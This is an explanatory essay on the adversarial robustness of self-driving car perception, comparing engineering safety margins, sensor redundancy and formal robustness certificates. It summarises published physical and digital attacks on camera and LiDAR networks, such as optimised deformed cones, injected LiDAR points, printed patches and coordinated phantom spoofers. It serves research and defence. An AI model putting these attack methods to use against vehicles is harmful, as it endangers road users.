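A classical safety margin needs a unit of load, but there are several ways to measure the size of a change to an image, and they can rank the same two changes differently. In an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, changing one value by 0.5 gives an L2 norm of 0.5, while changing every value by 0.01 gives 3.9. The L-infinity norm, which counts only the largest change to any one value, reverses the order, giving 0.5 for the first change and 0.01 for the second. Neither norm measures anything an attacker controls directly, such as the size of a mirror or the brightness of a lamp.

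Once a beam has held a heavy load, engineers can skip testing lighter ones. For a classifier, this reasoning holds at best for changes in the same direction. Surviving noise of length $100m$ is almost no evidence that the classifier will survive a change of length $m$ in another direction, and testing every direction is impossible when there are 150,528 independent ones and endless combinations of them.

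The failure point also differs from input to input. In one of Sutton and colleagues' networks, the label for the cat image changed after a chosen step of length 1.94, and the label for the aeroplane after 0.39. Across all the test images in the network for cats and dogs, the shortest step that changed the label averaged 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Because the spread is nearly as large as the average, the weakest inputs have almost no margin, and an attacker can wait for one of them. Steel beams also vary, but far less, and a designer can measure a sample and plan for a weak one.

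### Control engineers met a similar problem

Engineers have dealt with misleading margins before. A linear-quadratic regulator is a controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. It assumes that sensors measure the system's complete state, for example both position and speed. It has guaranteed margins of 60 degrees of phase and 6 decibels of gain (a factor of 2).

Sensors measure only part of the state and add noise, so engineers use a Kalman filter to estimate the state. The combination of filter and controller, called an LQG regulator, is optimal for a system with random disturbances of a known kind. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

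Doyle proved this with a counterexample that has only two state variables. If $q$ is the weight on errors and $\sigma$ is the assumed strength of the disturbances, the loop becomes unstable once its gain exceeds the design value by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{1}{(2+\sqrt{4+q})(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma})}.$$

The controller is optimal against random noise but can still fail after a tiny change of another kind, such as a gain error. An error of 5.6% is enough to destabilize it when $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, and the threshold falls to about 0.01% when both are 10,000.

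Margins can also mislead when several loops interact. Engineers often test one loop at a time and leave the others unchanged, and *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) warns that the results can be too optimistic. In a textbook example, a spinning satellite has two control loops. Each on its own tolerates any increase in gain and 90 degrees of lag. But if the two gains are off by $e_1$ and $e_2$ at the same time, stability requires

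$$1 + e_1 + e_2 + 101\,e_1 e_2 > 0.$$

If one gain error is zero, any increase in the other is harmless. But if one gain rises by 10% and the other falls by 10%, the sum is $-0.01$ and the satellite becomes unstable. Testing the loops separately misses this combination, much as testing with random noise misses the direction an attacker would choose.

Robust control, the field that grew out of such findings, replaced separate margins with a bound on the worst case. The designer first states how wrong the model $P_0$ may be, by allowing every real system of the form

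$$P = P_0\,(1 + W\Delta), \qquad |\Delta| \le 1.$$

The weight $W$ sets the largest relative error at each frequency, and $\Delta$ can be any stable error within that limit. If $L$ is the loop's amplification with the model $P_0$, and the loop is stable with that model, then it is stable for the whole set if

$$\left| W\,\frac{L}{1+L} \right| < 1$$

at every frequency. For the loop $L(s) = 2/(s+1)^3$, which has a gain margin of 4 and a phase margin of 68 degrees, the fraction $L/(1+L)$ peaks at exactly 1. The loop therefore tolerates every relative error below 100%. The worst error combines a 41% rise in gain with 45 degrees of lag. The loop easily survives either alone, but together they bring it to the edge of instability.

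This method doesn't assume that disturbances are random, so it could in principle cover disturbances chosen by an attacker. It needs a usable model and a justified set of errors. A control engineer can derive the model from physics, measure the hardware at many frequencies and choose $W$ to cover the differences between the model and the measurements.

Learned perception has no close equivalent of the reference model and physically based set of disturbances behind classical safety margins. The developer knows the network's equations exactly and can compute limits on how fast its output changes, though these are often too loose to be useful. But no equation defines which images show a pedestrian, so the developer has no reference against which to define an error. The usual set of disturbances, all changes whose norm is below some limit, is mathematically convenient but not based on physical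 attacks, so an attacker can use a disturbance outside it even if the developer proves stability for the whole set.

### Why is the boundary so close?

The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ explains why random tests miss the attacker's direction. It doesn't explain why the distance $m$ is so small, and researchers disagree about that.

One explanation is high dimension itself. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin illustrate this with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, where the correct label depends only on the hemisphere. The squares of the coordinates average $1/n$, so nearly all points lie close to the equator when $n$ is large. When $n$ is 150,528, at least 99.7% of the points are within 0.051 of the equator. Even a perfect classifier is then vulnerable, because the equator is the true boundary and almost every point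 is close to it. But this argument assumes an even spread, and real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) used a less artificial assumption in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They supposed that a smooth function $g$ generates images from many independent random factors, such as lighting and the shapes of objects. If a change of length $t$ in the factors never changes the image by more than $Lt$, and no class contains more than half of the images, then for every classifier

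$$P(\text{a change of length } \eta \text{ suffices}) \ \ge\ 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$, this is more than 80%. With 10,000 factors and $L = 1$, a typical image has a length of about 100, so a change of 2% would usually be enough.

The result applies to human vision as well. Either some changes this small can fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with that many factors, in which case the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem does not show which is true.

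A second explanation is that classifiers rely on features that predict the label well but are easy to change. In an example from a 2015 study of linear classifiers by Fawzi and colleagues, each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by adding up the pixel values, but it cannot recognise the direction of the line. In images of two by two pixels, with a brightness difference small enough to be hardly visible, a change of length 0.1 is enough to make it misclassify an image. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can recognise the direction and tolerates changes of up to 0.71.

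Both classifiers have perfect accuracy, so an ordinary test does not distinguish them, and training that rewards only accuracy does not favour the robust one. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are vulnerable because they are not flexible enough for the task. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier attributed the vulnerability to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, a related idea. If either explanation is right, better models and training should help. But where the fragile features carry real information, ignoring them lowers accuracy, and Bastounis and colleagues cite a proof that for some data high accuracy inevitably makes a classifier vulnerable.

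Limited data can have the same effect even when the model is the right one. In a hypothetical example, each image has 10,000 values. The averages of two classes lie 20 units on either side of the ideal boundary, and every value varies randomly by about one unit. A linear classifier that learns its direction from a single labelled image classifies about 99.99% of new images correctly, yet a typical image is only 3.9 units from the classifier's boundary. After 100 training images, that distance is about 17.9 units. The extra images barely improve accuracy, but they make the smallest change an attacker needs more than four times larger. A developer who stops collecting data when accuracy levels off would therefore leave the classifier much easier to attack than necessary.

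Several of these explanations may apply to the same network. More data or different training could fix a vulnerability that comes from fragile features or too few examples, but not one that comes from the geometry of the data.

The theorems do not show that vulnerability is unavoidable for images of roads. Bastounis and colleagues report a proof that, for certain well-separated data, every accurate network of a given size is unstable, while a larger network exists that is both accurate and stable. They also report that stable and unstable networks with perfect accuracy can have almost identical weights. A robust network may therefore exist that ordinary training never finds, and a developer could not recognise it by its accuracy. They acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical systems.

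### Robustness in practice

Experiments are less encouraging than the existence proofs. Bastounis and colleagues write that the weakness seems to affect all convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and almost any picture. In their demonstration, changes too small to see made SqueezeNet label a peacock as a scorpion, a Rottweiler or a toaster. SqueezeNet is a small and fairly old network, so the demonstration alone is weak evidence about current models.

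Opinions differ on whether defences are catching up with attacks. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which Bastounis and colleagues quote, found that better understanding of models had advanced both "without a clear winner". Bastounis and colleagues think attackers are ahead, and they cite Nicholas Carlini's view that defences from leading conferences have proved surprisingly easy to break. Zimmer and colleagues' infrared attack on traffic signs is consistent with their view, since common defences only weakened it.

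The failure of most sticker attacks on commercial cars does not contradict this. Wang and colleagues tested how well patterns transfer to unknown software, but did not measure the distance $m$ for the cars' own networks. An attacker with access to the software could search for that distance directly.

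## Why do redundancy and failure rates not cover an attacker?

Reliability engineers reach very low failure rates mainly by combining ordinary parts, so that the whole system fails only if several parts fail at once. If a camera channel and a LiDAR channel each err once in 10,000 cases, and their errors are independent, both err together at a rate of

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8},$$

or once in 100 million cases. A third independent channel of the same quality would lower the rate to one in a trillion. Researchers often recommend sensor fusion as a defence against spoofing on similar grounds, since an attacker who deceives one sensor still has to deal with the others.

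### Shared causes

The multiplication is valid only for independent errors. A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several channels at once, such as thick fog or a faulty power supply that both sensors use. A simple model splits each channel's error rate $p$ into a share $\beta$ that comes from common causes and a remainder that is independent:

$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

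If 5% of the errors share a cause, the joint rate is 5 in a million, which is 500 times higher than for independent channels. The independent errors contribute only 0.009 in a million, so reducing them would barely lower the joint rate. A third channel exposed to the same cause wouldn't help either. Engineers therefore try to reduce this share, $\beta$, by using separate power supplies, different suppliers and different physical principles. A camera and a LiDAR are a good pair for this purpose, because darkness affects the camera much more than the LiDAR.

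An attacker who targets both channels is a common cause that acts on purpose. During the attack, the joint error rate is simply the attacker's success rate $s$. If a share $a$ of all cases is under attack, the overall rate is

$$P = a\,s + (1-a)\,P_{\text{both}}.$$

With a success rate of 90% and one attack per million cases, the overall failure rate rises only from 5 to 5.9 in a million, even though a car under attack fails 90% of the time. The attack rate $a$ depends on what people want and how easily they can get it, not on the car. If someone publishes a method that works on a popular model, $a$ could rise to one in 10,000, and the overall rate would then be about 95 in a million without any change to the cars.

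### What failure-free tests prove

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each case, it gets through $n$ independent cases without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three million failure-free cases support a failure rate of at most one in a million. To support a rate of at most one in 100 million, a developer needs 300 million failure-free cases.

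The bound applies to an average over the conditions in the test. If condition $x$ makes up a share $w(x)$ of the test cases and the system fails in it with probability $p(x)$, the test measures $\sum_x w(x)\,p(x)$. An attacker looks for the condition with the largest $p(x)$, which may never have occurred in the test.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) provide an example in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. In a simulator, Baidu's driving software Apollo drove towards an ordinary traffic cone 100 times at 30 km/h and always stopped. By the formula, its collision rate in this situation is at most about 3%. When the researchers replaced the cone with a slightly deformed one whose shape they had optimised, the car hit it in all 100 runs. The 3% bound was correct, but only for ordinary cones.

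Testing random dents would have revealed a problem but underestimated the attack's success rate by a factor of about 12. On 100 recorded street scenes, Cao and colleagues compared the optimised cone with randomly deformed ones whose surface had moved by a similar distance on average. The random shapes escaped detection by both sensors in 8% of the scenes, compared with 100% for the optimised shape.

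### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares the finished lists of objects. It projects a LiDAR box onto the camera image and measures how well it overlaps with the camera's box there:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}.$$

Two 100-by-100-pixel boxes offset sideways by 20 pixels overlap by 8,000/12,000, or 67%. If the threshold is 50%, the software treats them as the same object.

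A car with a camera and LiDAR needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports. Suppose an attack makes the camera miss a pedestrian in 90% of cases, while the undisturbed LiDAR misses 1%, independently of the camera. If a report from either sensor is enough, the car misses the pedestrian in 0.9% of cases. If the software requires both, the car misses the pedestrian in 90.1%. Requiring both works better against false objects, because a rule that accepts either sensor's report also accepts a phantom that only one of them detects. With two sensors, no fixed rule protects well against both kinds of attack.

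Early fusion combines the sensors' data before any detector has produced a result. The software may, for example, project every LiDAR point onto the image and attach a description of the pixel it lands on. A single neural network then searches the combined data for objects. Many recent systems use a related method in which separate networks first extract features from each sensor's data and a shared network then merges them. The shared network can combine weak evidence from both sensors, such as a few LiDAR points and a blurred outline, which improves accuracy. But neither method produces a separate LiDAR result that could override a wrong camera result.

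### One object that misleads two sensors

Cameras and LiDARs work differently, but they observe the same surfaces, so a dent in a traffic cone changes its shading in the image and shifts the LiDAR points. Cao and colleagues used this to search for shapes that neither sensor's network would detect. They calculated how each candidate shape would appear to both sensors and minimised the sum of the two networks' confidence that an object was present. If both networks miss the object, no late-fusion rule can recover it.

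They tested four combinations of networks from Apollo and Autoware. The attack succeeded for all the cones and benches and for 91% to 97% of the toy cars, which resemble the networks' training data more closely. No point on the surface had moved by more than 2 centimetres along any axis. In a survey of 105 people, the altered cone seemed as innocent as a normal one. The success rate for the cone stayed above 95% at distances from 5 to 35 metres.

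The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a LiDAR past an altered cube 75 centimetres wide, and an older Apollo network detected it in 1 of 108 frames. The same network detected an ordinary box of that size in 84 of 99. They then lost access to the car, so they tested both sensors together on a miniature road with a cone at about one-seventh scale. At 18 of 20 positions, neither network detected the altered cone, while the system detected the normal cone at 19. Neither test involved a real car driving itself towards the object.

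The attacker also had full knowledge of the networks. A search that used only the networks' outputs succeeded in 9% of the scenes. However, shapes optimised for one combination of networks fooled the other combinations about 75% of the time, so an attacker may not need the exact software the target uses.

### False points where the camera sees a car

An attacker who feeds false data to the LiDAR doesn't need to tamper with the camera if that data is consistent with the camera image. A single camera measures an object's direction precisely but its distance only indirectly. Everything that could produce the same outline in the image lies within a long pyramid, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance.

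In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) placed false LiDAR points in this region, in front of or behind a real car. The camera still shows a car in that direction, so the fusion software can match the car's image with the false points and report the car at the wrong distance. In one example, 20 randomly scattered points about 7 metres behind a car were enough, although the car itself had 238 points.

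The car's size in the image is a weak check on its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres and a van 2.3 metres wide at 32 metres both appear about 72 pixels wide.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, four of which combine a camera with LiDAR. At distances of 15 to 40 metres, they could create a false object near almost every car. They counted a car as vulnerable if at least one setting worked, and they tried many combinations of 2 to 200 points and different distances from the car. The share of vulnerable cars can therefore be much higher than the success rate of a single attack. Even if 1,000 settings each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would work for practically every car, but an attacker on the road doesn't know in advance which one.

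The attack can also mislead the tracker, which normally filters out brief errors. In a simulated motorway scene, the attacker moved the false points farther away over five detections, or one second. The tracker accepted them, and the car ahead appeared to accelerate away. A cruise control that relied on this track would speed up towards a car whose speed had not changed.

In the physical demonstration, the attacker's laser and the victim's LiDAR were both stationary, and the LiDAR was the older VLP-16, whose scan is predictable. A newer LiDAR that varies its timing would scatter the false points only along the line of sight, so they would stay inside the frustum. But they would form a much longer cluster than Hallyburton and colleagues assumed, and their results don't show whether a detector would still register it as an object.

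### A printed pattern against early fusion

With early fusion, an attack on the camera can succeed even if the LiDAR data are correct and complete, and even though LiDAR contributes more than the camera to fusion models' accuracy. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six fusion models with printed patterns.

The researchers first measured which parts of the image most influenced the detections. In two models, the sensitive area covered the whole scene, so a pattern on the road could hide cars and pedestrians near it. Mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353. The other models were sensitive mainly at the objects themselves, so the attacker had to put the pattern on the car it was meant to hide. This second method worked on every model and lowered the target's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. That average includes a seventh model that used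 only cameras, so it may overstate the effect on fusion models.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a fusion model is only as strong as its most vulnerable sensor. Their results support this for early fusion, although the team needed access to the models to compute the patterns. Attacks on LiDAR can have a similar effect. In one case, removing LiDAR points made three fusion models miss nearly all pedestrians, even though the camera images were intact.

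### Two coordinated spoofers

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied an attacker who deceives the two sensors separately and makes the false data agree. An infrared projector would create the image of a pedestrian or car on a surface, while a second device injected matching LiDAR points. They added phantoms to 400 recorded street scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car, and the detection software accepted 342 of them:

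| Phantom | Accepted | Average confidence when accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 0.56 |

Khan and Hasan tested the attack only digitally, by pasting pictures of real objects into the images and adding matching points to the LiDAR data. Their 85.5% success rate therefore assumes that both spoofing devices work perfectly. If each device produced usable data half the time, independently of the other, the probabilities would multiply in the defender's favour and the success rate would be about 21%.

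The study also doesn't show that agreement between the sensors deceived the software. Khan and Hasan report no comparison in which they falsified only one sensor's data. They describe their detector, PointPillars, as part of an early-fusion system, but Hallyburton and colleagues class it as a LiDAR-only model. Falsifying the LiDAR points alone might therefore have achieved much the same result.

A phantom counted as accepted if its confidence was above 0.5. The median confidence for accepted phantom pedestrians was 0.56, so a threshold of 0.6 would have rejected more than half of them, but it would also have made the software miss some real pedestrians.

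In a physical version, the attacker would have to know how the car's camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other and synchronise the two signals to within tens of milliseconds. A car at 54 km/h moves 75 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so the projector and the LiDAR spoofer would both have to correct their aim continuously. Daylight would also limit the infrared image, as it did in the attacks on traffic signs.

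### How much research there is on fusion

*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, published from 2019 to 2025. In 41 studies, the attacker manipulated the input to the sensors. Seven covered attacks on the processing software and six on sensor fusion, with some overlap between the groups. Most studies used recorded data or simulations, and only 15 included real-world tests.

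Sixteen of the studies proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question. Khan, Islam and Hasan attribute the lack of tests partly to a belief that redundancy provides security by itself. They also cite practical obstacles. Fusion experiments need synchronised equipment and knowledge of several fields, and manufacturers rarely disclose how their fusion software works.

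The small number of fusion attacks is weak evidence either way. Fusion may be hard to defeat, or few researchers may have had the means to try. The survey also can't provide a typical success rate, because researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work.

### What fusion costs the attacker

Fusion stops many simple attacks. When Hallyburton and colleagues injected false LiDAR points regardless of what the camera showed, the attack usually succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion models, and less than 1% of the time against some of them. The fourth model was much easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. To defeat the better models, an attacker has to know roughly where a real car is and place the false points in line with it.

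This extra effort is hard to measure. Hallyburton and colleagues counted the smallest number of false points that created an object, which averaged below 20 for nearly all detectors and distances. By this measure, three of the four fusion models and one of the three LiDAR-only detectors were more robust than the rest. Fusion therefore doesn't consistently require more false points once the attacker places them correctly.

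Other comparisons are qualitative. Cao and colleagues note that attacking the camera and the LiDAR separately takes the combined resources of both attacks, is easier to notice and needs precise synchronisation, so they looked for a single object that affects both sensors. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attack using a printed pattern does not require the lasers and industrial 3D printers that earlier attacks on sensor fusion needed. None of these studies measures how much money or how many working hours an attack takes.

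Disagreement between sensors is also useful evidence of an attack. Suppose attacks on a single sensor occur in one in a million cases and always make the sensors disagree, while ordinary causes such as fog or dirt make them disagree in one in a thousand. A disagreement then raises the probability of an attack from one in a million to about one in a thousand, but about 999 of 1,000 alarms would still have an ordinary cause. The car can respond sensibly without knowing the cause, since it should also slow down when fog has impaired a sensor.

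An attacker who makes the sensor readings match removes this evidence. With the deformed cone, both sensors detect no obstacle on the road. With the points behind a real car, both sensors give the same direction, and the camera alone does not give a reliable distance to compare.

### Rating the attacker instead of the failure

Security engineers usually don't assign a failure probability to an attack. They estimate what the attacker needs, such as time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment, and then consider who has these resources and a reason to use them. The four attacks on fusion differ considerably in this respect:

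| Attack | Required knowledge | Required access | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformed object (Cao and colleagues) | Both perception networks, or similar ones | An object on the road | Miniature road with real sensors; full software in a simulator |
| Points in line with a real car (Hallyburton and colleagues) | The car's rough position and the LiDAR's scan | A laser with a clear line to the LiDAR | Stationary LiDAR and laser |
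| Printed pattern (Cheng and colleagues) | The fusion model | A surface in the camera's view | Physical tests of the pattern |
| Two spoofers (Khan and Hasan) | Relative position of the camera and LiDAR | Two synchronised devices aimed at a moving car | Digital insertion only |

A developer can use such a comparison to see where a defence would hinder an attacker most. Varying the LiDAR's timing makes precise injection harder but does nothing against the deformed cone. Keeping the networks secret makes the cone harder to design, but this helps less if shapes that work on similar networks also work on the target.

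The ratings rely on judgement and can become outdated quickly. In 2021, Hallyburton and colleagues assumed that an attacker could inject up to 200 points, the most anyone had demonstrated at the time, and noted that nobody had fully solved aiming at a moving vehicle. Sato and colleagues had passed the first limit by 2023 and overcome the second by 2025. A developer who dismissed the attack in 2021 because of these limits would have had to reconsider within four years, even if the car and its software had stayed the same.

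## What does a mathematical robustness certificate guarantee?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters a model's output on a given input. It covers changes that nobody has tried yet, so it stays valid when attackers find better methods or buy better equipment. In symbols, a classifier $f$ has a certificate for the input $x$ and the set $S(x)$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

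In most research, $S(x)$ contains every input within a distance $r$ of $x$, measured by a norm, and $r$ is the certified radius.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on $m$, the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack succeeds with a change of length 0.8 and a certificate has a radius of 0.3, $m$ is between 0.3 and 0.8. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded.

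The usual summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a stated radius. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and 50 of those have a certificate, its certified accuracy is 50%. No attacker who stays within the radius can push the model's accuracy on the 100 images below 50%. The model may also be robust on the other 30 images it classifies correctly, but nobody has proved it.

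### Following the changes through the layers

Bound propagation calculates the range of values that each neuron can take when the input changes. Consider a network with two pixels, two neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5.$$

A positive $y$ means "stop sign". For pixels of brightness 0.6 and 0.4, the neurons give 1.0 and 0.2, so $y$ is 0.3. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. The simplest form of bound propagation takes three steps:

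1. The first pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The first neuron therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0 and 0.4.
3. The output is at least $0.8 - 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$.

Because this bound is negative, the method can't certify the image, even though no attack exists. The first neuron reaches its minimum only if $x_1$ is 0.5, and the second reaches its maximum only if $x_1$ is 0.7, so the two can't happen together.

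A better method keeps the formulas instead of just the ranges. For all permitted changes, $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, so the output simplifies to $y = 2x_2 - 0.5$. The minimum of $y$ is 0.1, which proves that the label cannot change.

Larger changes can make $x_1$ smaller than $x_2$, which switches the second neuron off. The neuron's graph bends there, and the method replaces the bend with a straight line that never falls below the graph. This keeps the proof valid but loses some precision. For changes of up to 0.14, the method gives a lower bound of $-0.02$ on the output, so the certificate fails again. A tool can then split the problem into two cases. The output is at least 0.02 if the neuron is on and at least 0.22 if it is off, so the label is safe in both cases.

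| Method | Certifies changes of less than |
|---|---|
| Ranges only | 0.075 per pixel |
| Linear formulas | 0.133 per pixel |
| Linear formulas with splitting | 0.150 per pixel |

The last figure is exact, since lowering $x_2$ by 0.15 brings the output to zero.

Good tools split only where they have to, because each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases to check. Thirty such neurons give more than a billion cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of networks with this kind of neuron is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

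*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared thirteen tools, and the best ones combined linear bounds with splitting. To create hard problems for the competition, Kaulen ran the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, on six networks he had trained to be easy to certify. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per image, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000. For one network, it certified 60.3% of the images and left 14.3% undecided, so the network's true accuracy under the worst permitted change could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

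A car's camera may deliver 30 images per second, so a check that takes minutes per image is useful only in the laboratory. The developer learns how many test images have certificates, but not whether a given image from the car's camera on the road would have one.

### Limiting the sensitivity of the whole network

Another approach is to limit how strongly the network can react to any change. A function has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. For a classifier with several scores, the certified radius in the L2 norm is

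$$r = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ allows for the worst case, in which the highest score falls while the second-highest rises. If "stop" scores 3.1, "speed limit" scores 1.7 and $L$ is 1, the radius is 0.99. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise that calculating the radius takes a single run of the network. A car could therefore calculate a radius for every image it receives.

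A useful value of $L$ is hard to find, but multiplying the constants of all the layers always gives a valid one. In the two-pixel network, each of the two layers can stretch a change by at most $\sqrt{2}$, so $L$ is 2. Because the network has a single score, 0.3, the radius needs no extra factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and is $0.3/2 = 0.15$. This is again exact, because the first layer stretches every direction equally.

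Ordinary layers stretch some directions much more than others, and the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. The product of the layers' constants is therefore far too high an estimate of how much the whole network stretches. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give an $L$ of about a million, so even a score gap of 10 yields a certified radius of only 0.000007.

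Designers avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1, so the product is 1 at any depth. They often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate the data without stretching it. They also have to train the network to produce large score gaps, because tiny gaps give certificates that are valid but too small to be useful.

A large score gap alone is not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two networks on the same small photograph. An ordinary network had a score gap of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 to the photograph eliminated it. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of 0.24.

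Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach in *LipNeXt* to networks with one to two billion parameters. Earlier designs mostly had fewer than 100 million and improved little when made larger. The main change was to adjust the orthogonal matrices directly during training instead of computing them from other parameters at every step. Hu and colleagues also replaced the usual image filters with shifts of the data, after proving that a shift (with or without a change of sign) is the only filter of this type that preserves all distances.

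Attention, the core mechanism of transformers, does not fit this scheme because it multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its sensitivity has no upper limit. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of other networks. This gap affects vision-language models and many recent image classifiers, which are transformers. Bound propagation can handle attention, at least in small networks. The 2026 competition had a benchmark with two vision transformers that classify images, but they had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

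### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. If $p_A$ is the probability of the most frequent label, $p_B$ that of the second and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the certified radius in the L2 norm is

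$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is

$$r = 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16.$$

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $s$, most of the noisy copies could equally well have come from the original. In the worst case, the probability of the winning label drops to

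$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - s/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, it reaches 50% when $s$ is 1.16, and no other label can win while $s$ is smaller than that. Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz bound. After the conversion with $\Phi^{-1}$, the vote has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$, however erratic the original classifier is.

The software can only estimate the probabilities from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. Even if every run gives the same label, the number of runs limits the radius. At 99.9% confidence and with $\sigma = 0.5$, the limits are:

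| Runs per image, all with the same label | Lowest plausible $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

At 30 images per second, 100,000 runs per image would mean 3 million runs per second. The runs are independent, so many processors can share them, but a car has limited computing power. More noise also increases the radius, but only while the classifier still recognises most of the noisy copies.

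### How large the certified changes are

A radius of 1.16 sounds substantial for pixel values between 0 and 1. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change of this length that affects all of them equally shifts each one by

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.003,$$

which is less than one grey level out of 255. The noise in the same example has a typical length of 194, about 167 times the certified radius, but it mostly misses the direction an attacker would choose.

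Physical attacks make much larger changes. A patch that covers 5% of the image contains about 7,500 values. If it turns them all from black to white, the change has a length of about 87, or 75 times the radius. No plausible improvement in these methods would close that gap, and a radius that large would make little sense anyway, because it would also cover changes that turn one traffic sign into another, when the label should change.

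The highest certified accuracies from Hu and colleagues (January 2026) and from the networks in Kaulen's benchmark (July 2026) are:

| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
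| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues |

An L2 radius of 36/255 covers a shift of 36 levels in a single colour value if nothing else in the picture changes. An L-infinity radius of 2/255 covers shifts of up to two levels in every value at once. Rows with different norms are therefore not directly comparable. The L2 figures are records for Lipschitz-bounded networks. Randomised smoothing often certifies larger radii, but only with a stated confidence.

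Making a network certifiable also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The best ImageNet network in the table labels 57% of them correctly, while the much older ResNet50 exceeds 70%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart, so a network that only has to recognise traffic signs might lose less accuracy.

More training data raises certified accuracy, but slowly. The CIFAR-10 figures from Hu and colleagues depend on artificially generated extra images. Without those images, the best result at 36/255 was 73.2%. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

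### Certificates for patches

For stickers and printed patterns, a limit on the altered area is more realistic than a limit on the length of the change. Within that area, the attacker can choose any colours.

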